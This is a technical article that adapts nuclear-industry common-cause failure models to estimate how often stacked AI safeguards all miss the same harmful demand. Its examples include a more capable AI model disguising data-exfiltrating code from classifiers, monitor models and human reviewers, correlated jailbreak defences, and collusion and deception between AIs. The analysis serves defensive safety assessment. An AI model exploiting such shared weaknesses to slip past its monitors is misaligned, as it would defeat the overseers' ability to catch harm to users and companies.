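# Beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models for AI safeguards that weaken as model capability rises

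## Redundant safeguards and common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components from one shared cause within a period that matters to the system. It does the most damage in systems that rely on redundancy. For example, three pumps in one room are no better than one if a flood disables them all. Engineers in nuclear power and the process industries estimate this loss of protection with the beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models, which they fit to records of past equipment failures. AI developers face a similar problem when they put several safeguards between a model and a harm, because the protection depends on how often all the safeguards fail together.

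A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a harmful AI output or action, such as a classifier that screens text, a second model that monitors the first, a layer of fixed rules, or a human reviewer. A demand is a single occasion that calls for the safeguards, such as a harmful request or a dangerous proposed action. A safeguard's miss probability is the chance that it fails to stop a demand. A joint failure occurs when every safeguard in the group misses the same demand, which lets the harm through.

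### Stacked safeguards and the AND gate

Developers combine safeguards because no single one is good enough to use alone. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) describe how AI safety has moved from seeking a single dependable technique towards defence in depth, an old safety engineering principle. Defence in depth uses several protections, each intended to be sufficient, so that the system stays safe if some fail. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to this principle in published accounts of their safety work.

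Redundancy is attractive because several weak safeguards can together leave less risk than one strong safeguard. In Dung and Mai's illustration, a single technique that fails with probability 0.01 leaves a risk of 0.01. Ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 leave a risk of one in ten billion, provided that harm requires all ten to fail and that they fail independently.

Engineers draw this kind of reasoning as a fault tree. Stott, Britton and colleagues, in *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, trace the method to Bell Laboratories, which developed it in 1961 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top and works downwards to the basic failures that could produce it, joining them with logic gates. Under an OR gate, any one of the inputs is enough to cause the event above. An AND gate needs all of them. Safeguards against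 one harm sit under an AND gate, because a dangerous action goes through only if every safeguard misses it. (A demand meets the safeguards one after another, so people speak of safeguards in series. Reliability engineers would call the same arrangement parallel, since one working component is enough.)

The gate fixes the logic and leaves the probability open. For safeguards A, B and C, the chance that all three miss is

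Pr(A misses) × Pr(B misses, given that A missed) × Pr(C misses, given that A and B missed).

That expression is always true, but multiplying the three separate miss probabilities is correct only if B is no likelier to miss a demand that A has missed than any other demand, and likewise for C. Rausand defines independence this way in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides on risk assessment, and uses the term positive dependence for cases where one failure makes another more probable, so that the true joint probability exceeds the product. One failure can also make another less probable, as when a machine breaks down and stops heating and shaking its neighbour, which then lasts longer. But positive dependence is the usual case in risk analysis, and it makes the product too optimistic.

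Recent writing on AI safeguards multiplies the layers' miss probabilities and acknowledges that this assumes independence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the product formula for layered defences and complains that everyone recommends layers but nobody says what a layer is worth. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, multiplies the probabilities that an attack gets past each layer, then warns that three of its layers depend on the same understanding of meaning. An attack that gets past the check on the user's intent may therefore also get past the checks on the conversation's course and on anomalies. To correct for this, the paper proposes a formula that ranges from the plain product, at a correlation setting of 0, to the miss probability of the worst layer, at a setting of 1. For three layers that each miss one attack in ten, a setting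 of 0.5 gives a joint miss probability of 0.01, ten times the product.

There is also direct evidence against independence. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions. The experiment tested the defences on one openly available model against one adaptive attacker. In all fifteen pairs of defences that the experimenters could measure, failures were positively correlated, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75.

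If the ten techniques in Dung and Mai's illustration always fail together, the risk is 0.1, and nine of the ten contribute nothing. That risk is nine orders of magnitude higher than the one in ten billion calculated for independent failures. The techniques' individual failure rates are the same in both cases, so knowing them does not help in choosing between the two figures.

### What counts as a common cause

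Rausand's slides include an example adapted from process safety. Two sensors detect dangerously high pressure, and either can raise the alarm alone. Each can fail at random, independently of the other. But both sensors read the pressure through a single tap, and if solids plug the tap, neither can detect a rise in pressure. A technician who miscalibrates both sensors would have the same effect. A fault tree that shows only the two random failures under an AND gate omits what may well be the most likely way to lose both sensors.

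Rausand splits a shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several items failed. In the example, the solids are the root cause and the single tap is the coupling factor, so an engineer can address the problem by filtering the solids or giving each sensor its own tap. Rausand remarks that looking for coupling factors means looking for similarities, such as the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures or location.

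Industries differ on exactly what counts as a common-cause failure. In the nuclear definition, the failed states must exist simultaneously or within a short interval, while NASA's 2002 guide allows the whole length of the mission. The process-industry standard IEC 61511 counts only events that cause the system to fail. Some definitions also exclude cascades, in which one component fails and its load then breaks the next. For AI safeguards, the relevant period is a single demand, because one safeguard can make up for another's miss unless both miss on the same demand.

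### Where the three models came from

An engineer who knows about the plugged tap can add it to the fault tree as a separate event, but cannot do the same for shared causes that nobody has listed. In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) brought what it called common mode failures into the assessment of nuclear plants, but its method of quantifying them drew sharp criticism. Stott and colleagues quote Joel Yellin of the Rand Corporation, who judged the validity of the procedure "extremely weak".

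Fleming's beta-factor model dates from the same year. It divides a component's failures into those that affect only that component and those that disable the whole group, and beta is the fraction that disable the whole group. The analyst can estimate this fraction without listing the causes. However, the model cannot represent a shared cause that defeats only two components in a group of three. The multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models, both developed in the 1980s, add parameters for such partial failures. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Electric Power Research Institute compiled the methods in a joint guideline, NUREG/CR-4780, in 1988, and an updated guideline, NUREG/CR-5485, followed in 1998.

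All three models remain in use. American nuclear assessments rely mainly on the alpha-factor and multiple Greek letter models, while the beta factor is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, as *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) notes. Engineers have applied these models in new industries before. NASA adopted the nuclear industry's methods after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, and its later Constellation programme required alpha factors. Stott and colleagues wrote their paper because factors derived from nuclear plant data depend on assumptions about how those plants test their equipment, which might not hold for spacecraft.

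The common-cause group is the set of similar components that the analyst treats as interchangeable. The ratio parameters are the beta, Greek letter and alpha values, which split a component's failures into those it suffers alone and those it shares. A shock is a discrete event, such as the plugged tap, that makes a particular set of components fail at once. Stott and colleagues class all three models as non-shock models because they leave out the process that produces multiple failures. However, the models still count events in which a definite set of components, such as A and B or all three components, fails together from a common cause. This matters for AI safeguards because rising capability is hard to describe as such an event.

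### Three safeguards and a more capable model

Suppose three AI safeguards, A, B and C, examine the same demand, and any one of them can stop it. Each has the same miss probability, Q_t, averaged over all causes. If Q_t is 0.1, one demand in a thousand gets through when the safeguards miss independently, and one in ten when they always miss together. A common-cause model estimates where the true figure lies in that range.

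The equal miss probabilities are a simplification that the models impose through what Rausand calls a symmetry assumption. Under this assumption, the probability of a shared failure depends only on how many components it involves, so a failure of A and B is as likely as a failure of B and C.

Suppose the AI model improves. Let c be its capability level, meaning how able it is at the tasks that matter to the harm, and let p(c) be each safeguard's miss probability at that level. A more capable model might be better at hiding the purpose of a piece of code, which would make the code harder to recognise for a classifier, a monitoring model and a human reviewer alike. Each safeguard would still work as designed and catch many demands, but it would be more likely to miss any given one.

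Small changes in each safeguard's miss probability have a large effect on the probability that all three fail together. If each safeguard misses with probability p(c) at capability level c, and the misses are independent at that level, the probability of a joint failure is p(c)³. This is 0.001 when p(c) is 0.1, 0.008 when p(c) is 0.2, and 0.064, or about one demand in sixteen, when p(c) is 0.4. Each doubling of p(c) multiplies the probability of joint failure by eight, even though no single event has hit all three safeguards at once.

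Safeguards are conditionally independent if they miss independently at any fixed capability level. In that case, an analyst who knows c learns nothing about B from a miss by A. An analyst who does not know c does learn something, because the miss suggests that the model may be more capable than expected, which would make B and C more likely to miss too. Misses are therefore dependent whenever capability varies or is uncertain, even if they are independent at every fixed level. Conditional independence is itself open to doubt, since some demands are harder than others at any given capability. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, point out that reviewers with no component in common still miss the same hard inputs.

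Rausand describes a similar industrial case, in which rising humidity in a production room increases the probability of failure for each of several gas detectors. The detectors normally fail at different times, perhaps far apart, but Rausand still treats the humidity as the shared cause of a potential common-cause failure. The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a failed detector stays failed until someone repairs it, so two failures weeks apart can overlap. A safeguard that misses one demand, however, may catch the next, so three safeguards fail jointly only if they all miss the same demand.

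Dung and Mai offer some support for expecting p(c) to rise for several safeguards at once. They examined seven techniques for training AI systems to behave safely and judged four vulnerable to extreme or sudden growth in capability. Training on human feedback, for example, depends on people being able to tell good performance from bad, which they can no longer do when the performance is far enough beyond their own. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, would fail once the judge could no longer follow the arguments. Dung and Mai judged two of the other techniques free of this weakness and were unsure about the last.

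This is a reasoned opinion about training methods, self-described as exploratory, and it contains no measurements of p(c). p(c) also need not rise for every safeguard. A developer can upgrade a monitoring model along with the model it checks, and a rule that blocks all network access does not depend on recognising a clever request. The example assumes that p(c) rises for all three safeguards because a layered defence is most at risk when they weaken together.

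### A young field of risk modelling

Quantitative AI risk modelling offers little experience with such questions. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) applies methods from the nuclear and aerospace industries to AI. Those methods usually start by dividing a system into parts with known failure rates, such as the generators, transformers and breakers of a power grid, and then combining the rates. Nobody can divide a neural network that way, and its behaviour changes with further training and each new release. Assessors using the paper's approach therefore estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving exact probabilities.

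Little had changed a year later. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and concluded that the field "remains nascent". Researchers do not agree on whether fault trees, Bayesian networks or some other structure suits a given AI risk. Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. The assumption persists partly because replacing it takes a lot of work. Five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters have forty-five.

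Jackson and colleagues give an example of correlation that involves attackers. A model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware escape detection, because capabilities tend to rise together. For defenders, the same tendency could raise several miss probabilities together. Jackson and colleagues also observe that an insurer can check a flood model against flood records, whereas the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. For AI safeguards against such harms, analysts therefore lack an operating history, the record of failures and demands in real use on which the three common-cause models normally depend.

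Published uses of a beta factor for AI systems date from 2026. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply it to AI auditors that share components with the systems they audit, and *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies it to redundant AI agents that a shared cause can defeat together. In both, the dependence comes from something the systems have in common. Applying the three models to rising AI capability, which makes every safeguard more likely to fail without breaking any of them, is a new analysis with no established practice.

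## Choosing which safeguards to group and which causes to model separately

A common-cause model starts with a list of components. The nuclear guidelines, NUREG/CR-4780 and its successor NUREG/CR-5485, begin with this qualitative work. The analyst lays out the logic of the system and identifies groups of components prone to shared failures before estimating parameters and calculating a risk.

Suppose an AI model writes software for a company, and the harm is a program that secretly sends out customer data. Safeguard A is a classifier that scores each program, B is a second AI model that monitors the first, and C is a human reviewer.

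### Failures, demands and boundaries

The analyst first decides what counts as a miss for each safeguard. For A, a miss might be a score below the alarm threshold, for B a verdict that the program is safe, and for C an approval. It also counts as a miss if a reviewer spots the problem only after the program has run.

The analyst also has to define a demand carefully. A model could spread one harmful function over ten harmless-looking changes. If each change counts as a demand, there might be nothing in any of them for a safeguard to catch, but if the whole task counts as one demand, every safeguard missed it. If the model's own training to refuse harmful requests counts as a safeguard, the demand begins when the request arrives. Otherwise it begins when the model produces the program, and the miss probabilities of A, B and C apply only to requests that got past the refusal training.

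Nuclear analysts put each failure mode in its own group, so they model a diesel generator that fails to start separately from one that starts and then stops. Similarly, monitor B can be offline, or it can read the program and misjudge it. These failures have different causes, and an analyst who mixes them will have trouble identifying which causes B shares with monitor C.

The next step is to define the boundary of each component. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* describes a jailbreak experiment with seven defences: two filters on the surface text, a safety classifier, a prefix that encouraged refusal, a check on whether small changes to the prompt altered the outcome, and two probes of the model's internal activity. All seven depended on the same target model, even though they look varied. A diagram with seven separate boxes would hide that dependence.

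Pumps raise the same difficulty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) maintains a risk model for each American plant, and *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* proposes rules for grouping components in those models. It describes a 1998 event in which the same type of part, the packing, failed in two feedwater pumps, one driven by a motor and the other by a turbine. The NRC nevertheless advises against modelling such parts separately, because the data are so sparse that the added uncertainty outweighs the benefit, though the agency accepts that this may understate the risk.

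### Shared causes and coupling factors

Once the boundaries are drawn, the analyst looks for coupling factors, the similarities that would let one root cause affect several components. NUREG/CR-5485 gives six examples, and each has a rough counterpart among AI safeguards.

| Coupling factor | What to look for in A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Design | A and B built on the same base model or training data |
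| Hardware | All three reading programs from one logging service |
| Function | All three judging the same text by the same criterion |
| Installation | One team setting the alarm thresholds and writing the reviewer's instructions |
| Maintenance | One set of test cases used to retune every safeguard |
| Environment | All three facing the output of the same AI model |

The American standard for nuclear risk assessment requires analysts to consider service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. This list helps an analyst find similarities between components, but according to the NRC, no guidance explains how to weigh these factors when, for example, two otherwise similar components come from different manufacturers.

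*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer substantially more often if they shared a developer or base architecture. A shared base model is therefore a good reason to group A with B. A difference in supplier is a weaker reason to separate them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers also pick identical wrong answers more often than chance predicts, and warns that counting providers or model families may overstate diversity.

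Separate development does not guarantee independence either. Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently by human programmers to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a replication by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus with 48 AI-written versions, produced by five coding agents across 23 models, which also had substantial common failures. It also reports a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which a majority vote among five implementations from different models achieved less than half of the reliability gain expected from independent failures. These experiments concern exam questions and faulty programs, so they justify looking hard for coupling among safeguards but do not measure its strength.

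Analysts can also miss common causes by focusing too heavily on design. *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (Govardhan Rao, 2026) compares railway safety records with the defences that IEC 61508 recommends. The standard emphasises design, but most common-cause failures on the railways came from operations. This is a reason to study the staffing, alert queues and update schedules of AI safeguards as closely as model architecture.

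### Explicit and implicit modelling

Most assessments need both explicit and implicit modelling. Explicit modelling gives a shared cause its own event in the fault tree, as with the plugged pressure tap, and works for causes the analyst can name and quantify. Implicit modelling uses ratio parameters to cover the remaining causes, which Govardhan Rao calls residual causes.

Suppose the logging service cuts off long files, and in one harmful program in a thousand this hides the dangerous part from all three safeguards. Otherwise each safeguard misses with probability 0.1, independently of the rest. The probability of joint failure is then

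0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.002.

The logging fault causes about 1% of each safeguard's misses but half of the joint failures, so an engineer who tested the safeguards one at a time would hardly notice it. Modeling the fault as a separate event also shows the developer what to fix, which a ratio parameter cannot do.

Once the fault has its own event, the analyst has to remove it from the safeguards' miss probabilities and from any records used to estimate the ratio parameters, or the calculation will count it twice.

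An implicit model also discards information about causes. The alpha-factor model relies on an empirical ratio between independent and common-cause failures (O'Connor and Mosleh, *Extending the Alpha Factor Model*), so knowing why A failed does not change the model's estimate for B. The causal alpha factor method, which Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) assess in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, accounts for failure causes in the estimate.

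### Where capability belongs

Capability could count as a root cause, a coupling factor, or a condition that changes every safeguard's miss probability. It is hard to treat as a root cause because it cannot explain a particular miss by itself. If reviewer C approves a harmful program, the model's skill at disguising it is a reasonable explanation, since C might have caught a clumsier attempt, but the model is just as capable on the demands that C catches. Capability also has no frequency to estimate, unlike a root cause such as solids plugging a pressure tap.

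The argument for a coupling factor is better. A, B and C all judge the work of one AI model, much as gas detectors in one room are exposed to the same humidity, and NUREG/CR-5485 lists environment among its coupling factors. Two studies of model errors support this reading less directly than they seem to, because they measured the capability of the models making the mistakes (here, the classifier and the monitor), whereas c describes the model being watched. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more similar as their capabilities rise, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found higher correlation among more accurate models. These findings matter most when a developer upgrades monitor B. The new monitor may miss less, but its misses may overlap more with those of other AI safeguards.

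It seems most accurate to call exposure to the same AI model the coupling factor, and c the level of a condition in that shared environment.

Some experimental evidence supports looking to shared conditions to explain why safeguards fail together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested jailbreak defences that all wrapped the same target model. One shared condition, how hard each harmful behaviour was to elicit from the undefended model, accounted for 71% of the association between the defences' failures. The remaining association was no larger than the variation between repeated attacks. Its authors had expected the common target to explain the joint failures. The experiment did not vary the target, so it did not directly test the effect of rising capability. Difficulty may also matter less in other settings, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found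 that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

To treat capability as a condition, an analyst fixes the capability level c, estimates the miss probabilities at that level, and uses the ratio parameters for the remaining dependence. If the ratio parameters also have to account for capability, their values shift whenever the model improves. A new model release is better treated as a change in c than as a shock. Although it happens on a particular day and can weaken every safeguard at once, A, B and C can still catch the next harmful program.

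### Safeguards that are not alike

The models assume that all safeguards in a group have the same probability of a miss. The NRC applies this assumption by placing redundant components in one group if the analyst uses the same individual failure data for each of them, and generally in different groups if not.

Emergency diesel generators from several manufacturers pass this test, because the NRC pools their data. Many plants also have a backup generator for a station blackout, the loss of all the usual alternating-current power. If that generator needs different failure data, the NRC leaves it out of the group. Pooling different designs may overstate the chance of a shared failure, but leaving out the blackout generator may understate it, since the same technicians may maintain every generator on the site. The NRC asks analysts to treat this as an uncertainty and examine its effect.

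AI safeguards would often fail the test for grouping, because rising capability can affect each one differently. A fixed rule that blocks all network access may miss very little, and its miss probability may barely change as the model improves, until the model finds a route the rule does not cover. A human reviewer may catch problems in simple programs but miss them in programs too intricate to follow. A classifier may weaken when the model's output stops resembling the classifier's training examples. Refusal training is part of the model whose capability is rising, and a model that is trying to cause the harm may not refuse at all.

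Suppose a developer replaces the human reviewer with a rule layer. A and B each miss 20% of demands, and the rule layer misses 1%. If the misses are independent, the probability that all three fail together is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.0004. A symmetric model assigns each safeguard the average miss probability, about 0.137, which gives a joint failure probability of about 0.0026, more than six times too high. The symmetric model's upper limit on joint failure, 0.137, is also too high, because all three safeguards cannot fail together more often than the rule layer fails, which is 1% of the time.

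Forcing symmetry also hides which safeguard matters most. In this example, removing the rule layer makes joint failure a hundred times more likely, while removing B makes it five times more likely. Under the symmetric model, removing either one makes joint failure about seven times more likely.

Grouped safeguards need similar miss probabilities across the whole range of capability c that the assessment covers. If A, B and C all miss 10% of demands today, they pass the NRC's test, but they fail it if a more capable model raises the reviewer's miss probability to 40% and the classifier's to 20%.

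For the coding example, a sensible starting point is to group A and B if their miss probabilities rise together, and to keep C separate. The analyst can then model the causes that C shares with A and B, such as the logging fault, as explicit events. Putting all three in one group with a common p(c) simplifies the arithmetic, but it needs support from tests at more than one capability level.

### A table of shared failure modes

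Protections can be compared before any numbers exist, as Dung and Mai did in October 2025. They made a table of seven techniques for training safe AI systems and seven failure modes, which they define as conditions that leave a non-negligible chance of the technique failing. They chose the failure modes through a critical reading of the literature and then argued for each entry in the table. They left out monitoring and other checks on a finished model, so the table does not cover safeguards like A, B and C.

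The techniques include training on human or AI feedback, debate, and having a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Representation engineering directly alters a model's internal activity. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and answers questions without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, and a stronger system learns from the combined result.

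In the table below, "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable.

| Technique | Costs too much to adopt | Extreme or sudden capability growth | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Judging no easier than doing | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
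| Weak-to-strong supervision | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

(Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour that spreads widely after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Dangerous generalisation means that a system behaves well in training and differently elsewhere.)

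The three techniques that are easiest to adopt share five of the seven failure modes, so combining them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. At least one of the two resists each failure mode except dangerous generalisation, which affects every technique but Scientist AI. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering.

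The table's individual cells are less certain than they look. The table has "unclear" for extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the study's text calls it one. The table also has "no" for deception and collusion under iterated amplification, although the text says the technique may be prone to both.

We can't calculate the probability of joint failure from the table, because a "yes" doesn't show how likely the condition is or how often the technique fails under it. Suppose two techniques are both marked "yes" for a condition that has a 20% chance of occurring, and each fails half the time when it does. The same entries would fit a joint failure probability from this condition of 0.1 if the techniques always fail together, 0.05 if they fail independently under the condition, or zero if they never fail together.

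One column can also combine different causes. Human feedback and weak-to-strong supervision both have a "yes" for capability growth. Human feedback fails above some level of capability, however slowly AI systems reach it. Weak-to-strong supervision is vulnerable to a sudden jump in capability, which leaves the current model unable to supervise its successor. A gradual rise might therefore cause only human feedback to fail. An analyst making a similar table for AI safeguards should use separate columns for the level of capability and the speed of change.

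### Adversaries who arrange coincidences

In an interview with the online magazine Foom, Dung said there had been little systematic thinking about what defence in depth means for AI. A reader replied that studying correlated failures does not matter against an intelligent adversary, who can make normally unrelated failures happen at the same time. The reader thought the analysis might help with current systems but was inappropriate for more powerful ones. The article's author accepted the criticism.

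The objection is strong against any list of shared causes that treats attacks as accidents. Unlike a flood, an attacker can adapt to whichever safeguards still work, and may test prompts until one gets past them all, even if they have no common design. A sufficiently capable AI model might do the same to the safeguards around it.

An attacker who must find an input that defeats every safeguard will usually need more attempts if the safeguards' misses overlap less. Suppose the attacker draws fresh attempts at random and nobody intervenes. If three safeguards each miss 10% of attempts and always miss together, the attacker has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the misses are independent, a similar chance takes about a thousand attempts, which gives the developer far more time to notice and block the attacker. A skilled attacker will need fewer attempts because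 they can learn from each failure, but reducing the overlap still makes the search harder.

The best reply is therefore to define a demand as one attack by an attacker with stated skills, knowledge of the safeguards and number of attempts. Tests then measure how often all the safeguards fail under such an attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* shows that researchers can measure dependence between defences under attack. The reply still concedes part of the objection, because a figure measured against one attacker may be far too low for a better one. If the attacker is the AI model itself, its skill at finding shared weaknesses is part of c, and the analyst has to repeat the measurement as the model improves.

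### Signs of a badly chosen group

Overlapping groups can cause a risk model to count the same shared failure more than once. At one American site, the NRC found that each reactor's risk model put five diesel generators into seven overlapping groups, organised by reactor, manufacturer and type. The NRC recommended a single group in each model, containing that reactor's own generators and the blackout generator. An AI developer could make the same mistake by grouping a monitor with every safeguard from its supplier and again with every safeguard on the same servers.

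Test results can also reveal a poorly chosen group. In a symmetric group of three safeguards, every pair should fail together about equally often. If A and B share many misses but C rarely shares any with either, C probably belongs outside the group. The analyst should check that this pattern doesn't depend on how the testers labelled the results. In the jailbreak experiment described in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, the pair of defences that stood out changed across three labelling methods, and the experimenters dropped their explanation, which relied on particular mechanisms.

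A group also needs review if its members' miss probabilities diverge as the AI model improves, or if the only reason for excluding a safeguard is that it came from a different company.

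## Writing joint failure with the beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models

The three models rewrite a simpler one, the basic parameter model, which assigns a probability to every possible shared failure. They require interchangeable components, so let C now be a second monitoring model instead of the human reviewer. A, B and C each miss 3% of demands, so Q_t is 0.03. If they missed independently, all three would miss the same demand with probability 0.03³, or 0.000027, about one demand in 37,000.

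### The basic parameter model

Safeguard A can miss a demand alone, together with B, together with C, or together with both. Let Q_k be the probability of an event that defeats one specific set of k safeguards and no others. Q_1 is then the probability that A misses from a cause of its own. Q_2 is the probability that a shared cause defeats A and B but spares C, and Q_3 is the probability that a shared cause defeats all three. Under the symmetry assumption, Q_2 is the same for every pair. A belongs to two of the three pairs, so

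Q_t ≈ Q_1 + 2Q_2 + Q_3.

The sum is approximate because one demand can involve two of these events, such as an independent miss by A and a shared failure of A and B, and adding the probabilities counts that demand twice. For a group of m safeguards, the formula becomes

Q_t ≈ the sum, for k from 1 to m, of (m−1 choose k−1) × Q_k,

where (m−1 choose k−1) is the number of ways to pick the k−1 safeguards that fail along with A.

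The meaning of Q_k is worth checking in any source. Rausand uses the symbol both for the probability that one particular pair of components fails and for the probability that any pair fails. With three components, the second probability is three times the first.

Suppose a developer runs 4,000 harmful demands past all three safeguards and works out the cause of every miss. The numbers below are invented.

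| Event | Count | Probability for one specific set |
|---|---|---|
| One safeguard misses from its own cause | 324 | Q_1 = 324 / (3 × 4,000) = 0.027 |
| A shared cause defeats exactly two | 9 | Q_2 = 9 / (3 × 4,000) = 0.00075 |
| A shared cause defeats all three | 6 | Q_3 = 6 / 4,000 = 0.0015 |

The first two rows divide by three because there are three single safeguards and three pairs. The results add up correctly: 0.027 + 2 × 0.00075 + 0.0015 = 0.03.

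All three safeguards can miss the same demand in these ways:

- Each misses independently, with probability Q_1³ = 0.00002.
- A shared cause defeats one pair and the remaining safeguard misses independently. This can happen in three ways, with total probability 3Q_1Q_2 = 0.00006.
- One shared cause defeats all three, with probability Q_3 = 0.0015.

The total probability of joint failure is 0.00158, or about one demand in 630. That is 59 times what it would be if the safeguards failed independently, and 95% of it comes from the six demands on which one cause defeated every safeguard.

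The list leaves out one combination, in which one cause defeats A and B while another defeats A and C. Stott and colleagues question whether such combinations are valid and suggest defining shared failures as mutually exclusive, which gives the combination a probability of zero. Treating the two causes as independent would add 3Q_2², or about 0.1% of the total, so the choice hardly matters here.

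An analyst with a tally like this one could use the basic parameter model alone, but most analysts don't have one. Every test of a single safeguard helps to estimate Q_t, whereas shared failures are rare and seldom recorded. The beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models therefore separate Q_t from the ratio parameters, so analysts can estimate Q_t from tests of their own safeguards and take the ratios from other sources.

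### The beta factor

The beta-factor model has a single ratio, β, and treats every shared failure as a failure of the whole group. For m safeguards,

Q_1 = (1 − β)Q_t,

Q_m = βQ_t,

and Q_k is zero for every size in between. The probability that all m miss is βQ_t + ((1 − β)Q_t)^m.

The safeguards in the tally miss 360 times: 324 times alone, 18 times in the nine cases where two miss together and 18 times in the six where all three do. Since 36 of these misses are shared, β is 0.10. The beta-factor model then gives Q_1 = 0.027 and Q_3 = 0.003, and a joint failure probability of 0.00302. This is nearly twice the 0.00158 from the basic parameter model, because the beta-factor model treats the 36 shared misses as twelve complete failures when there were only six.

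The answer depends almost entirely on β.

| β | Q_1 | Q_3 | Probability that all three miss | Multiple of 0.03³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0300 | 0 | 0.000027 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.0285 | 0.0015 | 0.00152 | 56 |
| 0.10 | 0.0270 | 0.0030 | 0.00302 | 112 |
| 0.15 | 0.0255 | 0.0045 | 0.00452 | 167 |

Moving β from 0.05 to 0.15 triples the probability of joint failure. The calculation is still useful to an analyst who can't say which value is right, because even 0.05 makes joint failure 56 times as likely as it would be if the safeguards failed independently.

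The probability that all the safeguards fail together also cannot fall below βQ_t, however many are added. With β at 0.10, two safeguards fail together with probability 0.0037, and either three or four do so with probability 0.0030. If real shared causes often leave one safeguard working, this limit makes extra safeguards look less useful than they are.

Rausand also criticizes the model for holding a component's total failure rate fixed, so that when engineers remove a shared cause and lower β, the formula raises the rate of independent failures. Suppose the developer fixes half of the shared causes. Lowering β to 0.05 while leaving Q_t at 0.03 would raise Q_1 from 0.027 to 0.0285, although the safeguards have not become worse. The analyst should also lower Q_t to 0.0285, which Rausand says people often forget to do. The C-factor model avoids the problem by expressing shared failures as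 a fraction of independent failures instead of total failures.

### Multiple Greek letters

The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for each further component that a shared failure might reach. Each is a conditional probability, starting from a component that has already failed:

- β is the probability that at least one other component shares the failure.
- γ is the probability that at least two others share it, given that at least one does.
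- δ is the probability that at least three others share it, given that at least two do.

A group of three needs only β and γ. A's misses go unshared with probability 1 − β. They involve exactly one other safeguard with probability β(1 − γ), which divides equally between B and C, and they involve both with probability βγ. This gives

Q_1 = (1 − β)Q_t,

Q_2 = ½β(1 − γ)Q_t,

Q_3 = βγQ_t.

A group of four has three possible pairs and three possible trios containing A, so Q_2 = ⅓β(1 − γ)Q_t, Q_3 = ⅓βγ(1 − δ)Q_t and Q_4 = βγδQ_t. In general, write ρ_2 for β, ρ_3 for γ, ρ_4 for δ and so on, with ρ_1 = 1 and ρ_(m+1) = 0. Then

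Q_k = [1 / (m−1 choose k−1)] × ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_k × (1 − ρ_(k+1)) × Q_t.

In the tally, 18 of the 36 shared misses belong to complete failures, so γ is 0.5. The formulas give Q_2 = 0.00075 and Q_3 = 0.0015, and the joint failure probability is again 0.00158. For three safeguards, Q_t, β and γ carry the same information as Q_1, Q_2 and Q_3.

The beta-factor model is the special case in which γ is 1. If γ were 0, shared causes would never defeat more than two safeguards, and all three would miss with probability 0.00014. With β fixed at 0.10, the choice of γ can change this probability more than twentyfold, while moving β from 0.05 to 0.15 changes it only threefold. γ is also harder to estimate, because it depends on what happens within the small set of shared failures.

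The model also gives a better estimate of how much a third safeguard helps. If the developer removes C, misses that A shared only with C count as A's own, so the probability of an unshared miss becomes Q_1 + Q_2, or 0.02775. The probability that a shared cause defeats both A and B becomes Q_2 + Q_3, or 0.00225. A and B then fail together with probability 0.02775² + 0.00225, or about 0.0030. Adding C back roughly halves this risk, whereas it would make the risk 33 times smaller if the safeguards missed independently.

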